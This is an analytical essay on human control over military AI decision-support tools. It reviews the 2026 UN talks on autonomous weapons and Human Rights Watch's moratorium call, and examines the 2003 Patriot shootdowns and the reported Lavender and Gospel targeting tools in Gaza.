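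The experts' draft has changed its wording on control several times. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that a November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The next year's text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), reversed the order to "human judgement and control". By September 2026 the phrase was "control and human judgment".

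The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of a meeting in the group's last session. In it, the Israeli delegate complains that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, suggests that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Singapore's delegate objected similarly to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout the operation. In air defence, a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

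The ICRC took a middle position, telling the meeting that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The British delegate put even less emphasis on the operator, describing human mechanisms as only one part of the controls needed and warning against focusing on a single point in a weapon's life cycle. Boulanin and Lewis make a similar complaint about the focus on the end-user. Bangladesh's delegate worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

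The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, calls the agreement monumental in a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate was less happy because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and the group had deleted important paragraphs. Türkiye had agreed only after stating on the record, in another United Nations transcript, that references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

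The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened. In Løvold's account, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the final Saturday morning, the proposal on the screen was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

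JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will decide on its legal form only afterwards. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to JURIST the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

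There is some agreement on the substance, and states can work from the experts' report in the next round. But they have not agreed to negotiate binding rules even for weapons that act without an operator, and the mandate does not cover decision-support tools.

### When approval is empty

The experts' report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Pressing "approve" is an intervention, so a tool that waits for approval before anyone attacks seems to fall outside this description, even if the person spends only two seconds on the decision.

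The scope of this definition is less clear. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final text only requires them to be "operating together". In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the combination that finds and strikes a target can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the text could cover a target-nomination program because its output can feed an autonomous weapon, and the program might then need a legal review. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended, and the chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

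According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair also recorded that the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. The phrase does not cover a class of targets from which the system chooses. On this understanding, a weapon told to look for tanks is autonomous, while one sent against a column that the planners have identified may not be. The chair's statement does not address whether a planner has "determined" the target if a decision-support tool found the column and the planner accepted it without looking. The debate on decision support needs to answer that question.

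Under a narrow test, humans control a weapon if a person had to act before it was used and could have refused. Decision support passes this test by definition, whether the staff using it are careful or careless. A bad design could pass too. An army criticized for its autonomous weapon could add an approval button, give the operator two seconds to press it, and meet the test with nearly the same machine.

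A useful test of human control over decision support must examine the quality of the approval. The criteria could include whether the person had relevant evidence besides the tool's output, enough time to consider it, the training to doubt the output and the standing to reject it. Article 36's 2013 list already suggested this approach. However, these criteria are all matters of degree, so the test loses the simplicity that first attracted campaigners to human control.

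### What the autonomous weapons debate offers

In a 2025 study for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun asked how much of the work on autonomous weapons also applies to decision support. They conclude that policymakers should build on that work's insights into human-machine interaction and oversight, compliance with the law, and accountability. For both kinds of system, it is unclear how far people may rely on a machine to fulfil their legal obligations, and both have the known technical limits of AI.

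Lawyers ask whether users of an autonomous weapon can foresee and control the effects of force that it applies by itself, whereas the main legal worry about decision support is automation bias in legal assessments. Autonomous weapons also operate only in the phase of the targeting cycle when forces carry out the mission, while decision-support tools influence several phases. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search have no obvious equivalent for a program that helped to draw up a target list weeks earlier. Blanchard and Bruun add that decision-support tools have implications for human rights law as well as the law of war, and want research on the issues the weapons debate has neglected.

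They offer governments three options: include decision-support tools in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for the tools, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the tools and autonomous weapons could justify any of these, and that the choice depends on political and institutional willingness. They recommend that states at least consider a separate process.

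The review conference has since weakened the case for using the existing talks. States would be adding a harder subject, on which they have done less work, to a forum that could not agree on the word "negotiate". A separate process would need time and willing governments, but it would not start with the CCW's veto. The law on attacks already applies to any officer who uses a tool, which makes doing nothing specific attractive to governments, but that law does not specify how much checking is enough.

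### Human Rights Watch's call for a moratorium

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch submitted a briefing on military AI to informal UN exchanges in Geneva. The briefing focuses on AI that supports decisions to use force and leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the group has long sought a separate treaty. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots call for an immediate moratorium on all use of AI, including generative models, "as the basis for targeting decisions".

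The moratorium would last until states exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of people's rights, and make their systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. States would also have to ensure that decisions about life and death are deliberate and informed, and not automated in practice. All military systems would have to operate under meaningful human control, including control over speed and scale to keep the work "within the cognitive capacities of users".

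This last demand is the most useful addition to the older idea of control, because it shifts attention from the approval to the workload. Suppose a headquarters has six analysts who each spend eight hours a day checking nominations, or 2,880 minutes in total. If 30 nominations arrive each day, the analysts can spend 96 minutes on each. If a new tool produces 960 a day, they can spend only three. They have the same authority and the same approval button, but they can no longer check each nomination as thoroughly. A state could reduce the number of nominations, hire more analysts or stop using the tool, and any of these would help more than reminding the analysts to be careful.

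Human Rights Watch connects this to the law on precautions. It argues that if an army's own choice of an AI-enabled method leaves too little time to verify targets, the shortage of time cannot justify skipping verification. The briefing mentions Project ASGARD, a British prototype tried out in Estonia in 2025 that its promoters said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

The argument is strong for targets that will still be there tomorrow. The headquarters with 960 nominations chose to attack at that rate. The argument is weaker if rockets are about to hit a town, because the enemy then determines how quickly the state must act. Many cases lie in between. A state may say, for example, that it must strike quickly across a wide front before the enemy can disperse. It would still have to justify that speed by weighing its military value against the expected harm to civilians,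 rather than treat three minutes per target as unavoidable.

Human Rights Watch also cites inadequate testing as a reason for stopping now. It argues that armies are fielding tools before anyone has tested them reliably, and that data from one conflict may be the wrong basis for testing a tool in another. Users who cannot anticipate how a tool will perform lack the information they need to follow the rules on attack. In the group's view, they break those rules even if no civilian is hurt, and withdrawing the tool later is not a sufficient safeguard.

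A moratorium would prevent such experiments, but its scope is uncertain. If a military staff uses software to notice that displaced families have moved in beside a target, the software has influenced a targeting decision and may have saved lives. A moratorium that covered this use could make attacks more dangerous for civilians, but if it covered only tools that decide whether to attack, armies could say that their tools merely inform. A ban on using a tool's nomination of a target as the sole ground for attack would be easier to defend, though easier to evade by adding a token second source.

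### The quarrel over "responsible"

Human Rights Watch also objects to the vocabulary of recent declarations and summits on military AI. It grants that they have raised awareness, but says their abstract language of "responsibility" risks erasing states' existing obligations and obscuring where new rules are needed. For example, a general who promises to use AI responsibly appears to be offering something voluntary, even though verifying a target is a legal duty.

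Governments that prefer this language do not seem to have answered the briefing publicly, but their earlier statements suggest a reply. The American-led political declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI says that such use must comply with applicable international law. On this view, "responsible" practices such as training and testing are ways of carrying out the law, not substitutes for it. The British statement in Geneva supports a similar answer, in which people judge what the law requires and measures throughout a system's life put that judgment into effect. A text about good practice can also win the support of states that would refuse a treaty, and it can be revised faster than a treaty as the technology changes.

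This reply works when a government says which practice serves which obligation. Boulanin and Lewis make that connection, since their framework is meant to secure respect for humanitarian law and accountability for breaches. The complaint applies better to declarations that call for "responsible" use without saying what that requires. Governments can be just as vague about "control". At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, then said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves.

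### Two strikes under both frameworks

The table compares responsible reliance with human control in the sense most common in the weapons debate, which focuses on the person who approves or launches an attack.

| | Meaningful human control | Responsible reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A person's control over a weapon or an attack | The tool, the other people and the state policies on which a decision depends |
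| Moment of assessment | Mainly from the approval until nobody can call off the attack | From design and purchase to the review after the attack |
| Duty-bearers | Mainly operators and commanders, and the state that sends them | The state, which must build the framework, and everyone who contributes to the decision |
| What counts as failure | Nobody could make a real decision | Somebody had to rely on work without good grounds for trusting it |
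| Power to prohibit | Strong: a use without adequate control is unacceptable | Weaker: someone must first decide how good the grounds have to be |

Suppose that an operator has forty minutes to consider a nomination and full authority to refuse the strike. The tool's database lists the compound as an armed group's vehicle depot. The entry is eleven months old, but the screen shows it as "verified" and gives no date. The armed group has since left, and a furniture workshop now uses the compound and keeps its delivery lorries there. The operator studies recent images, sees lorries in the yard, reads the estimate of civilian harm, asks a colleague for a second opinion and approves the strike, which kills nine workers.

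The attentive operator had time, authority and apparently good information, so a test of the approval alone would reveal nothing wrong. Under responsible reliance, investigators look at the people who maintained the database, the designers who left out the date, and the officials who set no deadline for checking old entries. The operator may share the blame for not asking how old the entry was, but would have had no reason to doubt it if training had taught that "verified" meant recently checked. A supporter of human control could fairly object that Article 36 always asked for adequate information, which this operator lacked. But finding out why the operator lacked it requires examining the same database and officials.

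Suppose another operator uses a tool that independent testers examined last month in the same area. The testers found that 97 of every 100 nominations were correct, and the state's legal review covers this exact use. But headquarters sends nominations so quickly that the operator has eight seconds for each. The operator approves all 200 in less than half an hour, and at the error rate the testers found, about six of them are wrong.

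When a procedure allows eight seconds to assess a target, a test of human control works better than responsible reliance. Eight seconds is clearly too short to assess a target, let alone to weigh expected deaths against military advantage, whatever the tool's error rate. Under responsible reliance, a government could reply that its reliance was well founded because the tool was excellent and the testers were honest. The best answer is that the procedure is itself a state process on which nobody should rely. But somebody has to set a minimum time before anyone can use the framework to condemn the procedure.

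The purpose of the eight seconds also matters. If a targeting board had spent two days on each of the 200 targets, and the operator only had to confirm that no civilians had entered the area, a short final step might be acceptable. A test based only on the last click would wrongly condemn it. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot was in much the same position as this operator.

The greatest practical difference between meaningful human control and responsible reliance is that control more readily supports prohibitions. In a working paper for the experts' August session, the ICRC (2026) supported the draft's prohibitions on certain autonomous weapons, and it told the meeting that states should first rule out the systems that are hardest to control and then restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's moratorium follows the same logic. Responsible reliance more naturally produces a list of improvements, such as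 a date on the screen or a better test, which a state can make while it continues to use the tool. It could support a ban only once states agreed that some grounds for reliance are too poor to act on.

### How tracing narrows the gap

The difference shrinks if human control is defined as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Under their tracing condition, investigators of the workshop strike must ask whether anyone understood both that entries could be nearly a year old and that they would be held responsible for the consequences. If no one did, the army lacked meaningful control, even though its operator was attentive. If a data manager understood both and kept quiet, the strike can be traced to that manager, but the tracking condition still fails because the target list did not change when the compound's use did.

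The eight-second approvals do not satisfy the tracing condition through the operator, who had no chance to understand any of the targets. They might satisfy it through a commander who set the pace, knew that about six of the 200 would be wrong, and accepted responsibility for those errors. Uncomfortably, the operator's approval would then have contributed nothing to control. But the tracking condition gives a reason to object, because nothing in the procedure would have responded if a family had arrived at one of the sites after the tool nominated it.

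On this reading, meaningful human control covers databases, designers and commanders as well as operators, and it usually points to the same people as responsible reliance does. However, tracing requires at least one person who understands the system and their own role, whereas responsible reliance concerns what each contributor could reasonably trust. A state could try to satisfy the tracing condition on paper by appointing a colonel to answer for the tool. The appointment would satisfy it in practice only if the colonel had read the test reports, knew how old the data were and had the power to slow or stop the nominations.

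## The Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. Armed forces rarely publish much about why a targeting decision went wrong, but they did in this case. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its study of Patriot's performance in the war.

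### One minute to decide

The Tornado had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base and was at almost 18,000 feet. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the aircraft. The symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them.

The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment answers automatically, but it received no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The RAF Board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

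According to the Board, the software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features by which it recognised hostile missiles. The identification check was therefore not independent of the software's classification. A crew who took the missing reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice, as the analyst in the port might have done with the lorries.

The crew seems to have made the final decision to fire. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the system's wrong identification. The Board also describes the crew as deciding whether to engage. Where its summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. Some doubt remains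 because John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, suggests in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units commonly used the automatic mode, which needs no approval.

### The software and the identification equipment

The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they reflected the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

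The Tornado's identification equipment (IFF) had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The battery could send signals in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board considered that the missing codes made the accident more likely. This is plausible but not certain, since a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying in either mode.

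The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough resolve to fix the problem properly.

Even rare errors mattered because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) lists eleven engagements by American units: the nine missiles, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The two mistakes amount to about 0.005 per cent of flights but 18 per cent of engagements, and a crew deciding whether to fire needs the second figure. The record was even worse for targets displayed as anti-radiation missiles, as the Tornado was on this crew's screen, because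 it was the only such target that American Patriot units engaged in the war.

### The people on both sides

Most of the people involved did what their procedures required. RAF ground staff tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and it worked. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times. But some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, and the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any signal during the mission. The crew could use the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The Board also thought the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

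The airspace planners contributed more directly. If they had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and their missiles' likely arcs, the Tornado might have taken a different route. In July 2003, before the Board had reported, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The Board later found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures.

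As for the Patriot crew, the Board found that they were fully trained. The trouble was what the training had taught them.

### Training, rules and a missing radio link

The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Army expected, and Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But the habits crews learned in training were dangerous when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

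Training had also concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the skies. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a crew trained for this war might have wondered what had launched this one. A crew with one minute to decide has little time to consider that question, so training and the rules of engagement should address it beforehand. The Board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft they had taken for a missile.

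The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the widest available picture of the airspace. The Board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Army had put the battery into operation, with permission to fire, before the equipment arrived.

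Much of this was foreseeable. In a briefing on the lessons of the war, which Government Executive obtained, the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been reliably identified in earlier exercises and tests. Hawley had written an unpublished paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. An Army specialist who read it after the war told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

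### Judging the crew

The crew could have refused to fire, which is enough to satisfy a narrow test of human control. But their control was inadequate under a test that examines the quality of the decision, because they had only a minute, no independent evidence, and training that discouraged doubt. This is a criticism of their situation more than of the crew themselves. The practical remedy would be to give operators better information and, where possible, more time.

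Responsible reliance leads to a similar view of the crew. They had poor grounds for trusting the symbol, but little in their training would have shown them how weak those grounds were. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory, which reviewed the shootdowns in 2004, found automation bias among Patriot crews but traced their shortcomings to decisions that developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The team concluded that the crews had done what they were trained to do.

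Responsible reliance widens the search for causes beyond the console. No improvement in the Patriot crew's control would have revealed the failed power supply in the Tornado's cockpit. An inquiry limited to the person who fired might never have examined the RAF's warning light or ground checks. The Tornado's crew were also relying on other people, including planners who had not allowed for the missile batteries and an American crew they could not see.

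Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, goes further and describes risks such as brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". This is only partly true of the Tornado shootdown. The breadth of the criteria was a design problem, but Patriot's designers did not choose the flight routes or deploy a battery without its radios. The paper also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, but the Army changed some of them after the shootdown, with mixed results.

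### A second shootdown and the later changes

After the Tornado's loss, commanders first had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard failed within days. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

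Commanders had introduced the standby step to give people a second look. According to Hawley, the director did not know or had forgotten that ending standby would cause an automatic launch. An extra human step is of little use if the person taking it misunderstands what it does.

The US Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held this authority over Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

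The U.S. Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio links for battalions and software changes to improve identification and classification. The RAF commander who reviewed the Board's findings recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

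The Army found it harder to change its training. By 2017 instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that courses had not become substantially longer. The Army still moved people on before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new software, similar mistakes occurred when events did not follow the script. American policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly twenty years, but in Hawley's experience people claimed to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

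### Nobody charged

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. It found no negligence, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody had faced charges or discipline. Its officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and cited the broad criteria, the weak rules of engagement and the IFF. Both accounts are accurate, but the American one leaves out the causes for which the United States was responsible.

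After the second shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias.

The inquest into the deaths of the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, took place in October 2006. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable", said that the Patriot crew had been inadequately trained, and criticised placing the battery so close to a busy flight path. He recorded a narrative verdict, which describes how someone died instead of assigning a standard category such as accident or unlawful killing. Five months later, he returned a verdict of unlawful killing for Matty Hull, a British soldier who died when American pilots fired on his vehicle. According to *Matty Hull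 killed "unlawfully"*, a news report on that inquest, the foreign secretary admitted that British coroners could not compel American personnel to attend or release information.

Neither the Ministry of Defence's summary nor the Defense Science Board's names anyone who set the criteria, deployed the battery without its equipment or left Mode 4 unrepaired. This is an unusually well-documented example of the problem of many hands. The investigators could say which decisions had contributed to two deaths, but no individual had to answer for them.

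### How far the comparison goes

Patriot was a rule-based system, so investigators could compare its written criteria with the Tornado's flight and conclude that the criteria were too broad. A machine-learning tool may contain no such criteria, so investigators would have to infer its weaknesses from tests.

The crew also believed that a missile was about to hit them. Staff who check target nominations at a headquarters are rarely in immediate danger from the target, so it is fair to expect them to be more sceptical and to have more time to act on their doubts.

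Finally, the victims were allied airmen. The rules on distinction and proportionality do not generally govern mistakes against one's own side, so the inquiry never had to decide whether the Patriot crew had taken all feasible precautions. The inquiry was also easier because Britain had the wreckage and the US Army's cooperation, yet it still took twelve months against a target of fourteen weeks. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to difficulty in getting American technical data in a usable format. Relatives of civilians who die in a strike on enemy territory have no data recorder and no allied government to seek information on their behalf.

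## Lavender and the Gospel: target nomination in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two AI decision-support tools, Lavender and the Gospel, in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants, while the Gospel suggests buildings to attack. There is much less public evidence about these tools than about the Tornado shootdown. Most of it comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the news site +972 Magazine, and from the IDF's own statements. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

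### How the Gospel proposes buildings

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force had run out of useful targets within weeks. The IDF therefore set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a "bank" of targets before the next war. The directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted messages and data on people's movements, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*. The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, processes this material and proposes targets for brigades and divisions. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. IEMed (2025) describes a third tool, Fire Factory, which the IDF first used in combat in 2021 to plan air strikes quickly.

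+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. They said the Gospel's recommendations included the homes of suspected militants. Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and commanders set a general limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, forces could attack any target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. One former officer said a person looked at each target before the attack but did not need to spend long on it.

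The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. Software explains only part of this increase. In the first five days, half of the targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. People had decided years earlier on a policy of attacking such buildings, and intelligence sources said its main aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

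### How Lavender marks people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a later +972 investigation, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. They said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learns from data on known members and looks for similar features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

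In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from data on a few confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, the software's makers cannot tell from the training data alone how often it flags civilians, and have to check its results to find out.

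Before the war, the IDF attacked people in their homes only if they were senior militants. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one, find the address and establish when the person was there. After 7 October, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home, whatever their rank. The list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands, too many for the old procedure.

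According to Abraham, a name then passed through several steps. Officers set a threshold score, and anyone above it became a possible target. An officer checked that the person was a man, on the assumption that the military wings had no women. Officers then entered the name into tracking software. One of the programs, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the man entered his family home. A targeting officer marked the house, and staff compared the expected civilian deaths with the limit in force at the time. Aircraft then bombed the house, usually at night and with unguided bombs to save the more expensive guided ones.

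### Two conflicting accounts

The IDF rejects much of this in an official description (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026). It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people whom forces may attack. It says that a trained analyst must assess the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. It also says that neither tool's output may be the sole basis for a target, and that the tools reduce mistakes by directing analysts to relevant and recent information. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also played down its system by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

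| Reported figure | Who gave it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked, at the peak | Four of the officers who spoke to Abraham | No such kill list exists |
| Errors in about 10 per cent of cases | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | Its published description gives no error rate |
| About 20 seconds to review a name | One senior officer, describing personal practice | An analyst independently examines every target |
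| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, one giving each number | Staff assess the expected harm of each strike individually |

These accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. People in armies often ignore good rules under pressure. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

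Some of the military's denials are hard to reconcile with its own officers' earlier statements. When Abraham's report appeared, the IDF said it did not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024). But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he stressed that people made the final decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but it worked the way Lavender reportedly does.

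The officers' account has weaknesses too. They are anonymous, and they disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, but others said that the army only approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast recorded two years into the war, Abraham said that checking that the target was a man had remained the only check on identity for many months. Some of the officers defended the practice, however, so they had little reason to invent its faults. One argued that in war there was no time to examine the evidence against every junior militant.

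Other reporting supports parts of the officers' account. A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior IDF officers had argued about whether the tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny. In the version published by the NZ Herald, the IDF replied that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Abraham said on the podcast that the New York Times had confirmed the limit of 20 civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the IDF in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

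Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more argument than independent evidence about Lavender. A June 2026 paper by Woodcock and Rehak concludes that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law, but Rehak says their knowledge of the data behind it comes from journalists. *Naza*, a documentary released that September, presents soldiers' testimony, but Abraham co-directed it. He had also reported on an Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, so it cannot show how many people died because of false nominations.

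### What "90 per cent accurate" means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people who did not belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The IDF did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of mistaken killings. The number of wrong names may have been higher than 3,700. A 10 per cent error rate would leave 33,300 correct names, but +972 reported in 2023 that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad might account for the difference, but the list was longest when officers had set the threshold low, and the error rate was probably higher then.

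The phrase "90 per cent accurate" is also ambiguous. According to the officers, an internal check of names that Lavender had already selected found that nine in ten were right. A developer could use the same phrase for a tool that finds 90 per cent of all fighters, but a much larger share of the names on its list could be wrong.

In an invented example, a territory has 500,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters and 480,000 are civilians. A tool finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. Its list contains 18,000 fighters and 9,600 civilians, so about 35 per cent of the people on it are civilians. As with the warehouses in the port, this share is high because harmless cases far outnumber real ones. The developer could still advertise the tool as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies 488,400 of the 500,000 adults correctly.

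Suppose commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets. The tool now finds 95 per cent of the fighters but also flags 5 per cent of the civilians. The list gains 1,000 fighters and 14,400 civilians, so 56 per cent of the people on it are now civilians. An officer who still relied on the error rate measured at the old threshold would greatly underestimate that share.

A senior IDF officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. The officer said the broader definition of a Hamas operative at times included police officers and civil defence personnel.

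### Can a score make someone a target?

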